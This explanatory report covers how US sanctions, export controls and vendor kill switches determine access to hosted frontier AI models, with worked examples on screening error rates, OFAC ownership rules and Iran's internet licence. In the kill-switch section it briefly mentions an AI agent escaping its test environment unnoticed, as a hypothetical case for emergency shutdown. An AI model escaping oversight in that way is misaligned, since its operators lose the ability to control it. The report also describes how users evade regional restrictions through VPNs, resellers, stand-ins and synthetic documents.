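# How sanctions compliance and vendor kill switches shape who can use frontier AI

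## What are sanctions, export controls and kill switches?

The most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, mostly run on servers that their makers own or rent, and customers reach them over the internet. A maker can therefore cut off a person, a company, a country or everyone, and a government can order it to do so. The United States has two main bodies of law for giving such orders. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people and places, and export controls require permission before certain things go abroad or reach foreigners.

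A hypothetical translation company in Lisbon sends documents to one of these models all day and gets drafts back. One Friday evening, every request returns an error. The company has paid its bill, kept to the provider's terms and changed nothing in its code. A few hours earlier, the US government sent the provider a letter, and the provider complied by turning the model off. This example resembles a real event. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order of 12 June 2026 about foreign nationals led the company, which develops the Claude models, to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

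### What the provider keeps and what the customer holds

The Lisbon company never had a copy of the model. A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training (billions of them in a large model), and its architecture, which is the design that determines how a computer combines those numbers. Anyone who has both and enough computing power has a working copy. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights and architecture on its own servers or on a cloud company's. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

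Software makes these requests through an API, the provider's interface for customers. A business customer usually identifies itself with a key, a long password that the provider issues and checks with each request. After a cut-off, the customer still has its key, its own software, and any prompts and answers it has saved, but the provider no longer accepts the key.

An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes the weights as files. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without sending anything to the developer, so the developer can't block use by refusing requests. A developer that regrets the release or receives an order can take the files off its site, stop publishing updates and change the terms for later versions, and it might also sue. None of these steps disables copies people have already downloaded, and those people can pass on further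 copies.

The need for computing power limits this independence. Large models run on expensive chips, and many users of open-weight models rent the chips or pay another company to host the model. These users depend on that provider instead of the developer, and the provider can end the service much as a developer can.

### Three uses of the phrase "kill switch"

A kill switch usually means a vendor's power to end service at its own discretion. The vendor may close an account because the customer broke its terms or did not pay, or leave a whole country for business reasons.

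A state can also order a vendor to do this. Officials then make the decision, but the vendor still operates the switch because only it controls the servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein used the term in this sense when he described the June order's practical effect as a "global kill switch" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Engineers and legislators often use "kill switch" differently, to mean an emergency shutdown of a system that is doing harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) traces the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. US policymakers have proposed similar requirements for AI, some of which would let officials order the shutdown.

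In this report, "kill switch" means the power to withdraw a hosted model from some or all users, whether the vendor acts for its own reasons or under a state's order. "Emergency shutdown" means stopping a dangerous system. The two have different aims but can use some of the same tools. For example, a vendor can block a customer's API access to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model or to drop a customer who has not paid. A company that loses access because of its owner's nationality may not have been using a dangerous system. Ending someone's access also does nothing about an AI agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing, a case for which Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several broader interventions might be necessary at once.

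### Whom one may deal with, and what may go where

Since the leading developers are American, US law matters most. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named persons, governments, sectors or territories. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions. It dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked Chinese and North Korean assets after China entered the Korean War. It now runs dozens of sanctions programmes, according to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

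Many of these programmes apply to parties named on a list. The main list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, has thousands of names. US persons generally may not deal with anyone listed, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Other programmes cover whole territories, such as Cuba and North Korea, and typically ban services as well as goods. These bans apply to ordinary residents even if they have done nothing wrong. US citizens and permanent residents must comply wherever they live, as must everyone inside the United States and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches.

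Export controls are based primarily on the item rather than the customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers nearly all goods, software and technology that are in the United States or of US origin, though most published information and software is exempt. An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence. In guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explains that the need for a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it. For example, a chip may need a licence for export to China but not to Canada.

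Sanctions restrict whom a company can deal with and export controls what it can export, but this distinction is rough. BIS also keeps lists of suspect parties, and some OFAC programmes restrict exports, so a single sale may have to satisfy both offices. For AI, a more practical difference is how the two regimes treat services, because a hosted model is a service. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review, whereas BIS has traditionally left cloud computing outside the EAR. It is therefore disputed whether answering a foreigner's prompt can count as an export. Until 2026, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

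In both sanctions and export control law, a licence is a government's permission to do something the rules otherwise forbid, unlike the software licence under which a developer publishes an open-weight model. OFAC issues general licences, which are public and which anyone who meets the conditions may use without applying, and specific licences, which cover only the people and transactions they name. BIS grants licences on application and calls its standing permissions "license exceptions". A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since the exporter can apply and the government can agree, but if the requirement takes effect immediately, trade stops until the government answers.

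### Foreign persons, deemed exports and "is informed" letters

Much of what follows depends on who counts as a foreigner. BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the EAR, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. Those groups include refugees and asylees, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes. The term also covers foreign governments, as well as companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. "Foreign national" has the same meaning in the EAR, so it too can refer to a company.

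Under export control law, someone who lives in the United States can still be a foreign person. UW Research's *Foreign Person*, a University of Washington page, applies the term to people on study and work visas. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but she would not be if she had a green card. OFAC's sanctions rules, by contrast, bind everyone on US soil, so the engineer on a visa must obey them just as her American colleagues do.

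Now suppose her employer shows her controlled source code on a screen in the Seattle office. The employer has made a deemed export to Canada, even though nothing has left the country. The rule covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Even a conversation or a look at a screen counts as a release if it reveals the technology. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine executes. The export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer grew up as an Iranian citizen and later became Canadian, the EAR treat the release as an export to Canada alone. According to Boston College, the separate regulations on arms exports are stricter and would count Iran as well.

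The deemed-export rule affects an AI developer mainly through its own employees. Rozenshtein observes that a control on model weights alone would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers a developer needs to fix a security problem. It would not affect ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

BIS normally creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to all exporters. An "is informed" letter lets it impose one on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. The letter sets out which items or activities now need a licence, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. Ignoring it carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. The letter can cover items that were not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently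 Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) gives the example of chip companies that received such letters in 2022, before that October's broad new restrictions on chip exports to China. OFAC has no direct equivalent to these letters.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA, the chip designer, that it needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China. As a result, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when its H20 sales came to $4.6 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). The company's announcement does not call the notice an "is informed" letter, but the notice had the effect BIS describes, imposing a new licence requirement on a named firm without waiting for a general rule.

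### The companies between a model and its user

The translation company in Lisbon may have no contract with the model's developer. It might subscribe to a program from a software firm in Berlin, which reaches the model through an American cloud company and collects its fees by card. Each of these businesses can interrupt the service.

| Company | What it supplies | What stops if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
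| Developer | The model, and the right for others to offer it | Every product that relies on the model, for the users or places affected |
| Cloud reseller | Servers, accounts and billing through which customers reach the model | Access through that cloud; the developer may still sell access directly |
| Application maker | The program the user sees, and the account that sends its requests | That program, for the users it drops |
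| Payment company | Card processing or transfers | The user's means of paying, and then the service when the next bill falls due |

A suspension usually affects users further down the chain. If the cloud company suspends the Berlin firm's account, all of that firm's customers lose the service, including those with no connection to the reason for the suspension. Each company also judges its own legal risk. An American payment company must itself satisfy OFAC, whatever the developer has concluded about the same customer, so the most cautious firm in the chain can decide whether everyone after it has access.

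These roles sometimes overlap. A developer may sell its own application, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. Further down are the owners of data centres, networks and chips. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that whoever has technical control at one of these levels may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. They also stress that this control can be narrow or broad, since a network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

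Export controls now apply at this lower level too. The November 2026 BIS rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. These companies may have trouble renting the machines to train an open-weight model further, even if they already have its weights.

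## How does a provider cut off a user, and how precisely can it do so?

A provider can refuse a request in a fraction of a second, but working out whose requests to refuse is harder because the rules depend on facts about people and companies that a server can't observe directly. Four of these facts are easy to confuse: location (where someone is now), residence (where they live), nationality (which country they are a citizen of) and, for a company, ownership (who holds its shares).

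A user's location, residence and nationality often point to different countries. In October 2026 a Russian citizen wrote on Reddit that Anthropic had blocked his paid Claude account just after he uploaded his passport. He lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), so his location and residence are in New Zealand but his nationality is Russian. A week's holiday in Tokyo would change only his location. A company's owner and office can also be in different countries. If a group from Shenzhen bought 60% of a translation company in Lisbon, the company would have a Chinese majority owner but the same office, staff and internet connection.

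Access rules depend on different facts about a user, so a check that works well for one rule may be useless for another. Anthropic's policy of 12 November 2026 ties access to location and company ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The US order of June 2026 concerned nationality, and an embargo on a whole territory mainly affects the people who live there.

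### Network location, phone numbers and payment cards

Every request reaches the provider from an IP address, the number that identifies a machine or network on the internet. Network operators hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to countries. The provider can look up the address and refuse the request before the model processes it.

The lookup finds the last machine that forwarded the request, which may not be the user's. A virtual private network (VPN) passes traffic through another server, often abroad, and the provider sees only that server's address. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) implies that some of this use came from China. The lookup can also wrongly cut off a visitor, such as a Lisbon translator on a week-long work trip to Shanghai.

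Even perfect geolocation wouldn't reveal the other three facts. The Canadian engineer in Seattle and her American colleague share an office network, so their requests can arrive from the same IP address. Only the Canadian is a foreign person under US export control law, but nothing in the traffic distinguishes the two.

Phone numbers and payment cards are slightly better evidence of residence, since a phone company or bank in a particular country issued them. OpenAI asks for a phone number before a user creates an account's first API key. Anthropic requires a phone number, a card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian. These checks run when the customer signs up or pays, so the provider may not notice a change of card until the next bill. They can also indicate the wrong country even when nobody is trying to evade them, as when a migrant keeps an old number or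 a student pays with a parent's card.

A Chinese card is weak evidence that its holder is in China, and the provider may want to serve Chinese cardholders who are elsewhere. Claude's payment page recently began offering UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and accepting China as a billing region, although Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language history of Claude account bans, reports that some users joked that the change was a trap.

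### Accounts and API keys

An account gives the provider a longer record to judge, covering past locations, payments and requests. According to Meduza, Anthropic wrote to a banned user in Georgia that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had then reviewed them, but it did not name the violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. The ban takes effect immediately, but the user can still log in to appeal, export data or delete the account.

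A suspension closes one account, but its owner can open another with a different email address and phone number. The provider can also misjudge a user. 袁 describes a user in China who had prepared for a regional ban but lost an account more than a year old because Anthropic's system mistook the user for a minor.

For business software, the provider can revoke an API key, and every product that uses the key stops working at the next request. But the key identifies only the paying customer. Suppose the Berlin software firm serves the translation company in Lisbon and also, against its contract, a client in an embargoed territory. Requests from both clients leave the same server in Berlin with the same key. The provider's location check returns "Germany" each time because it locates the server rather than the clients. The provider could require a code for each end user, but it would have to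 trust the Berlin firm to assign the codes correctly.

Providers therefore rely on contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* restrict customers and their users to supported countries, and its *K12 Terms*, for schools, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that offer access outside the countries it lists. Such terms leave much of the checking to API customers, who may have worse tools than the provider and less reason to use them.

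Nationality is even harder to trace through such a chain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign employees might reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that forwards their requests. When an agent runs overnight, no user is present whose nationality could be checked, and its results may go to a whole team.

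### Names, owners and identity documents

Name screening compares the details a customer enters with lists of sanctioned parties. The software has to accept near matches, because Arabic, Russian and Chinese names have several spellings in Latin letters. Looser matching flags more people who merely share a name with someone on the list. The comparison takes seconds, but a person may need much longer to decide whether a match is real. Screening misses anyone who signs up under a false name, and the provider must rescreen existing customers as the lists change.

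Checking who owns a customer takes more research. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, no matter where the companies themselves operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains that such companies may be unable to resist pressure from the authorities in their owners' home regions, even when they operate through a foreign subsidiary.

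To apply a rule like this, a provider needs shareholder records, which some countries don't publish, and a method for calculating indirect ownership. Suppose the Shenzhen group owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 80% of the Lisbon firm. Multiplying the shares gives the group 48%, below the limit. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the Lisbon firm, so a provider that follows majority stakes down the chain would bar the firm. Checking could take days, and a later sale of shares could change the answer.

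Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may have to show an original government photo ID and take a live selfie, while an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported area can lead to a check, EconoTimes reports. A user whose check fails because of a blurry photo can try again, then ask staff to review the case.

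OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out similar requirements for some products and models. A business may have to provide tax or registration numbers, official documents and a description of how it plans to use the service, and OpenAI may run "compliance or risk screening" on the application. One person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI gives no further details about a refusal and does not override results manually. Rejected applicants keep the access they already had.

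An identity check establishes different facts depending on which document the user picks. A passport is good evidence of nationality but poor evidence of residence. A driving licence usually shows where the holder lived when they got it and may not mention citizenship. The engineer in Seattle could pass an identity check with a Washington State licence without revealing that she is Canadian. Her Canadian passport wouldn't settle her status under US export control law either, since it doesn't show whether she has a green card.

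This may help explain the complaints about passports. Users in Georgia and Armenia told much the same story as the man in New Zealand. Yet Anthropic's policy lists the countries where it offers service and has no rule about citizenship, and Meduza notes that some people with Chinese passports passed. According to EconoTimes, one user said Anthropic approved him on 31 October and closed his account after a second review on 12 November. Anthropic may have treated a passport as evidence of where its holder lived, or the passport may only have confirmed earlier signs, such as past use from Russia. We can't tell which from the posts, and Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published.

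### Cloud resellers

A developer may know little about customers who buy its model through a cloud company, because the cloud company holds their accounts. The developer can still impose its limits on them by contract. For example, the 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud require customers and their users to stay within the countries Anthropic supports (Anthropic, 2024). If the developer finds a violation, it may have to persuade the cloud company to act, but the cloud company can then close the account quickly. A cloud "region" is the location of the data centre that does the computing, so it doesn't show where the user is.

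Chinese companies, including Ant Financial and ByteDance, allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*). Ant reportedly gave staff corporate accounts, which they used through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity (OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*). A location check on that traffic could correctly return Singapore. An ownership check on the Singapore entity could have revealed the connection to Ant.

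### Withdrawing the whole model

A provider can also stop serving a model to everyone. Each request names a model, and the provider can set its servers to reject requests for that model or send them to a different one. The provider can do this within hours and without any information about users, and no one can get around it with a false document or a VPN. But it also cuts off every customer who was entitled to use the model. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had no immediate way to check users' identity and withdrew both models from everyone.

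Customers may not know which of their programs depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for alternative names, automatic fallbacks and services that might keep sending requests to the two models. Software that switches to a vendor's newest model by default may have started using one of them without anyone choosing to.

### What a 2% error rate does to ten million accounts

Unless a provider withdraws completely, it has to decide which customers to cut off, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and the rules bar 100,000 of them (1%). Its screen catches 95% of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

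| | Restricted accounts | Permitted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95,000 | 198,000 |
| Left open | 5,000 | 9,702,000 |

The provider blocks 293,000 accounts, about two-thirds of which belong to people entitled to the service. The screen correctly clears 98% of permitted customers, but permitted customers outnumber restricted ones 99 to 1, so it wrongly blocks more people than it correctly blocks.

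Suppose a stricter screen catches 99% of restricted accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Misses fall from 5,000 to 1,000, while wrongful blocks rise from 198,000 to 495,000. The provider therefore blocks about 74 more permitted customers for each extra restricted account it catches. If a customer brings in $100 of profit a year, the stricter screen costs the provider $29.7 million a year. It is worth it financially only if the average expected penalty for a missed account exceeds $7,425.

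Overcompliance means refusing more customers than the law requires to avoid the risk of a violation. The provider doesn't count the harm to a wrongly blocked customer, such as a missed deadline or broken software, unless the customer can sue. A provider that fears a heavy penalty may even find it cheaper to drop everyone with a certain passport than to examine individuals.

Figures on how often providers ban users by mistake are hard to find. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, for violations of every kind, and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. In the previous half-year, it had banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which could reflect more mistakes or more generous reviews. This share is a poor guide to the error rate across all bans, since fewer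 than 4% of bans were appealed in either period. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to people who had registered them in bulk and would not bother to appeal, but some wrongly banned customers must also have decided not to appeal.

Providers also have a financial reason to be lenient. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, customers the company later found in breach of its policies or terms accounted for about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 calculates this as $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and attributes a considerable part to Chinese users, but the prospectus figure covers all breaches, and breaches of regional restrictions may be a small part of it.

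### Ways round the checks

Many people in China use Western AI tools with a VPN and a foreign phone number and payment method. Claude users there still often report sudden suspensions, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article from June 2026.

Others buy from resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A reseller runs a server abroad, sends its customers' requests to the provider through a pool of accounts and takes payment in Chinese currency. The provider sees only the reseller's address and accounts, much as it sees only those of the Berlin firm. Willison (2026) notes that some resellers get access by abusing free trials, using stolen cards or passing requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. Qian reports that separate suppliers provide the accounts and phone numbers, so another reseller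 can replace a banned one within hours.

Identity checks have made evasion harder and created a market for ways around them. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian-language *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that sellers now offer synthetic documents and stand-ins who verify an account in their own name and hand it over. Companies use subsidiaries and shell accounts for a similar purpose. In *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa expected the checks to threaten Chinese businesses that had been getting round Anthropic's restrictions. Qian doubts that the checks will stop determined users, though part of her evidence comes from informal conversations. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many users get through.

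The blocks make access worse for those who evade them. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resellers and found that many were passing off other models as the ones customers had paid for. Qian cites one service sold as "Gemini-2.5" that scored 37% on a medical test on which Google's official version scored about 84%. Resellers can also read and keep everything their customers send, and some may sell the logs for distillation. The checks also burden users unevenly, because a reseller with hundreds of accounts under other people's names is much harder to find and ban than someone who pays with their own card and uploads a real passport.

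### The privacy cost of better screening

The provider in the example could reduce its wrongful blocks by asking everyone it flags to show identification. It would then collect documents from 293,000 people, including 198,000 it had no reason to exclude, and would need more information to find out where they live or who owns their employer.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* added a category called "Verification Data" for consumer accounts on 8 July 2026. This data can include facial geometry templates, measurements that software uses to match images of a face. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic says it can view these records, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if a consumer allows their use in training. CyberInsider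 found no stated retention period for identity documents, selfies or face templates, only a promise to keep personal data no longer than reasonably necessary.

A leak of this material would be hard to repair because people can't change their faces as they would a password. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 Persona files had been accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

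Some of the harm falls on people who have never used the model. Qian reports that agents recruit stand-ins in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete checks in person. She warns that buyers can reuse the stand-ins' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the stand-ins to deal with the legal consequences.

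## What do sanctions require of an AI provider?

A provider can break US sanctions law without knowing it, which is one reason providers screen customers so heavily. A US provider must not serve certain named people, companies those people own, or people in a few embargoed territories, unless an exemption or a licence applies. Providers exclude more places than the sanctions require. Iran is the hardest case, because it is under embargo but a standing licence for internet communications probably permits some uses of a chatbot.

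### From a national emergency to a frozen balance

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. An executive order can then freeze property or ban transactions, and it usually describes the kinds of people and companies that officials may add to the sanctions lists. OFAC writes the detailed regulations.

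The newest Cuba programme followed this path. President Trump declared an emergency on 29 January 2026 and signed Executive Order 14404 on 1 May. According to OFAC's *What does Executive Order (E.O.) 14404 of May 1, 2026*, the order allows sanctions on, among others, foreigners who operate in certain sectors of the Cuban economy. Cuba was already under a much older embargo based on a different statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act.

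Suppose a customer with $500 of prepaid API credit turns out to be on the Specially Designated Nationals list. The provider can't refund the money. OFAC tells companies to hold blocked funds in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States and report them within 10 business days and again every year. The customer still owns the money but can't use it. If the customer is instead a resident of North Korea with no link to a blocked person, the provider refuses the transaction and reports the refusal.

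### When 30% and 25% make a blocked company

Many blocked companies do not appear on any sanctions list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose a software firm in Dubai applies for API access. One blocked businessman owns 30% of it, another owns 25%, and investors with no sanctions history own the rest. Neither man has a majority, and a search of sanctions lists for the firm's name finds nothing. But their stakes add up to 55%, so a US provider must treat the firm as blocked. If the second man sold 6 percentage points to an unconnected buyer, the blocked share would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer apply, provided the sale was genuine.

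Under its guidance on indirect ownership, OFAC traces stakes of 50% or more down the chain and does not multiply percentages. If the Shenzhen group in the earlier example were blocked, its Singapore holding company would be blocked too, and so would the Lisbon firm, even though multiplying the stakes gives the group only 48% of that firm. A blocked person with 40% of the holding company would not cause either firm to be blocked.

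The rule covers only ownership, so a company whose chief executive is on the list but owns no shares is not automatically blocked, although a provider still can't sign a contract with him. OFAC's rule applies to stakes of 50% or more, while Anthropic's ownership rule applies only above 50%.

### What a violation can cost

OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a provider may have to pay even if it had no reason to know that dealing with a customer was prohibited. As of January 2025, the maximum penalty for each violation of IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a blocked person pays $20 a month for a chatbot for a year, and OFAC treats each payment as a violation, the provider earns $240 and faces a theoretical maximum penalty of $4,532,400. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. OFAC has ten years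 to bring a civil case under IEEPA, and companies must keep their records for the same period.

Actual penalties are usually much lower. OFAC considers what the company knew, how good its compliance programme was and how it responded, and may halve the base penalty for a company that reports itself. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $2.98 million for 1,339 apparent violations, or roughly $2,200 each. It had supplied software and services to blocked persons and to users in places such as Crimea, Cuba and Iran, often through resellers that gave it incomplete information about the final customers. A provider that sells its model through the Berlin software firm has much the same difficulty knowing who the final customers are.

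PayPal paid more per violation in 2015, when it settled 486 apparent violations for about $7.66 million, or roughly $15,800 each, although the transactions totalled less than $50,000. Its staff had dismissed several alerts about one customer on a sanctions list.

The stricter screen in the earlier example made financial sense only if the average expected penalty for a missed account exceeded $7,425. Per violation, Microsoft's settlement was less than a third of that and PayPal's was about twice that, before allowing for the chance that OFAC never discovers the violation. But one account can produce many violations, and a company's lawyers may care more about a rare, very large penalty than about the average. Enforcement against technology firms continues. *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), a log of OFAC's actions, lists an October 2026 settlement with the networking company Extreme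 Networks, alongside a non-prosecution agreement.

### Is a chatbot's answer "informational material"?

The Berman Amendment to IEEPA, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using the statute to regulate trade in information and informational materials, even indirectly. The exemption covers books, films, artworks and news feeds, in any format, whether or not anyone pays for them. An American publisher can therefore sell a novel to a reader in Tehran, which raises the question of whether an American company can also sell that reader a chatbot's answers.

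The provider has a reasonable argument under the amendment's text, since an answer is information and the medium doesn't matter. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because banning the app would indirectly regulate the videos and other material on it. A company challenging the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has also argued that the models and their outputs are informational materials. That argument may work better against sanctions than against the order, because export control law lacks the amendment's limit, as Harvard Law Review points out.

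OFAC reads the amendment more narrowly. Its Iran regulations exempt only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, not commissioned work. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks for it, so on this reading a subscription resembles hiring a writer in New York to produce documents for a client in Tehran, which is a service and needs a licence. Once an answer exists, though, an American could email it to a friend in Iran much as she could send a magazine article.

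A court could reject OFAC's reading. The TikTok cases don't settle the question either, because TikTok carried material that people had made, whereas a chatbot provider's own system generates text on request. A cautious provider would probably not rely on this argument alone to serve an embargoed country.

### The internet licence for Iran

The licence for Iran gives providers a clearer legal basis. OFAC first allowed free services for personal internet communication in 2010 and added paid ones in 2013. General License D-2, issued in September 2022, dropped the word "personal" and named more kinds of service. In May 2024 OFAC moved these provisions into section 560.540 of its regulations and archived the separate licence, though many people still call them D-2.

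OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) permit "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". Examples include chat and email, social media, video conferencing, e-learning platforms and automated translation. The regulations also permit cloud services that support any of these or any other transaction the Iran rules allow. OFAC says the examples are illustrative, so unlisted services can also qualify.

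The list doesn't include a general-purpose chatbot, and whether one qualifies may depend on what the user does with it. A student in Tehran who has the model translate an email to a professor in Lisbon seems to be covered, because automated translation is on the list and the email is a communication. If she asks for help with an essay, the closest comparison may be office software. OFAC has decided that paid productivity suites and desktop publishing programs qualify if they meet the other conditions. The case is much weaker if her uncle uses the same model to run his company's payroll, because OFAC (2024) generally doesn't treat payroll software as incident to communications. Debugging code falls somewhere between these examples.

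The word "chat" in the regulation is weak evidence that it covers chatbots. The word appears beside instant messaging and email, which suggests conversation between people, whereas a chatbot's user exchanges messages with the provider's own system.

The provider also has to decide before it knows what the student will ask. OFAC requires each program in a software bundle to qualify separately, so a seller could supply an office suite without the payroll program. But a model's translation and payroll abilities come from the same weights, so the provider can't remove one as it would a program. It could instead offer Iranians a translation app or a tutoring service built on the model, which would be easier to defend than the full chatbot.

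Several limits apply even to a service that qualifies:

- A provider may not knowingly supply a paid service to the Iranian government, which may include a state university. It may supply a free service that is open to the public.
- US banks can process payments for permitted services, but not by debiting or crediting an Iranian account. A user in Tehran would need an account elsewhere, so a free service is much easier to provide than a subscription.
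- The permission doesn't cover any activity involving an item that needs a licence under Part 744 of the export control rules. BIS used Part 744 for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. If a hosted model counts as such an item, a similar letter could take it out of section 560.540 overnight.

HSF Kramer's *OFAC Releases New Iran Internet Guidance* (2023) notes that companies unsure whether a service qualifies can contact OFAC's compliance staff or request formal guidance. If the service is paid, OFAC expects the provider to take reasonable, risk-based measures to keep it from blocked persons. A provider could apply for a specific licence for other activities that support internet freedom in Iran, and OFAC considers these applications case by case.

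The permission can also extend to intermediaries. OFAC says a cloud company may rely on section 560.540 when its non-Iranian customers serve people in Iran, provided the cloud company carries out due diligence. So if the Berlin firm offered a messaging app with built-in translation, its American cloud provider would not have to cut the firm off just because some users were in Tehran.

### What changed for Iran, Cuba and Syria

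On 24 August 2026 the Treasury began a new campaign against Iran and suspended five general licences, which covered personal remittances, conferences, sport, academic exchanges and certain US university programmes in third countries. On 8 September it also suspended permissions for aviation and ship refuelling, according to OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). The internet permission, section 560.540, appears to remain in force. It is not among the suspended permissions, and *Latest Research System Updates* records no suspension of it up to 20 November.

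The August suspensions still matter for some AI services. One of the five suspended licences had allowed Americans to support literacy and wider access to education in Iran, as Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) explains. A provider planning an AI tutor for Iranian schools can no longer use that licence and would have to show that the tutor is an e-learning platform under section 560.540. It also couldn't charge a government school.

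On the same day, OFAC added technology and four other sectors of Iran's economy to those open to secondary sanctions, which target non-American companies and banks for dealings that may have no American participant. A US provider already needed permission to sell to Iran, so the change mainly concerns companies such as the Berlin firm. If that firm did significant business with an Iranian software company, OFAC could block the firm, and US developers and cloud companies would then have to stop serving it. Davis Polk sees the move mostly as a signal of enforcement priorities, because OFAC already had similar powers. OFAC also says that non-Americans don't generally risk sanctions for transactions that a US person could carry out without a specific licence, so a service that clearly fits section 560.540 should be fairly safe.

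OFAC took a similar step on Cuba in November, with a determination on the electronics, manufacturing, marine and technology sectors. According to OFAC's (2026) guidance on the original five sectors, the order authorises officials to sanction foreign persons they determine to have operated in a named sector. It does not automatically sanction everyone who works there. The determination has little direct effect on American AI providers because the embargo already bound them, but a Spanish company that resells an American model to Cuban software firms now faces a greater risk of being sanctioned.

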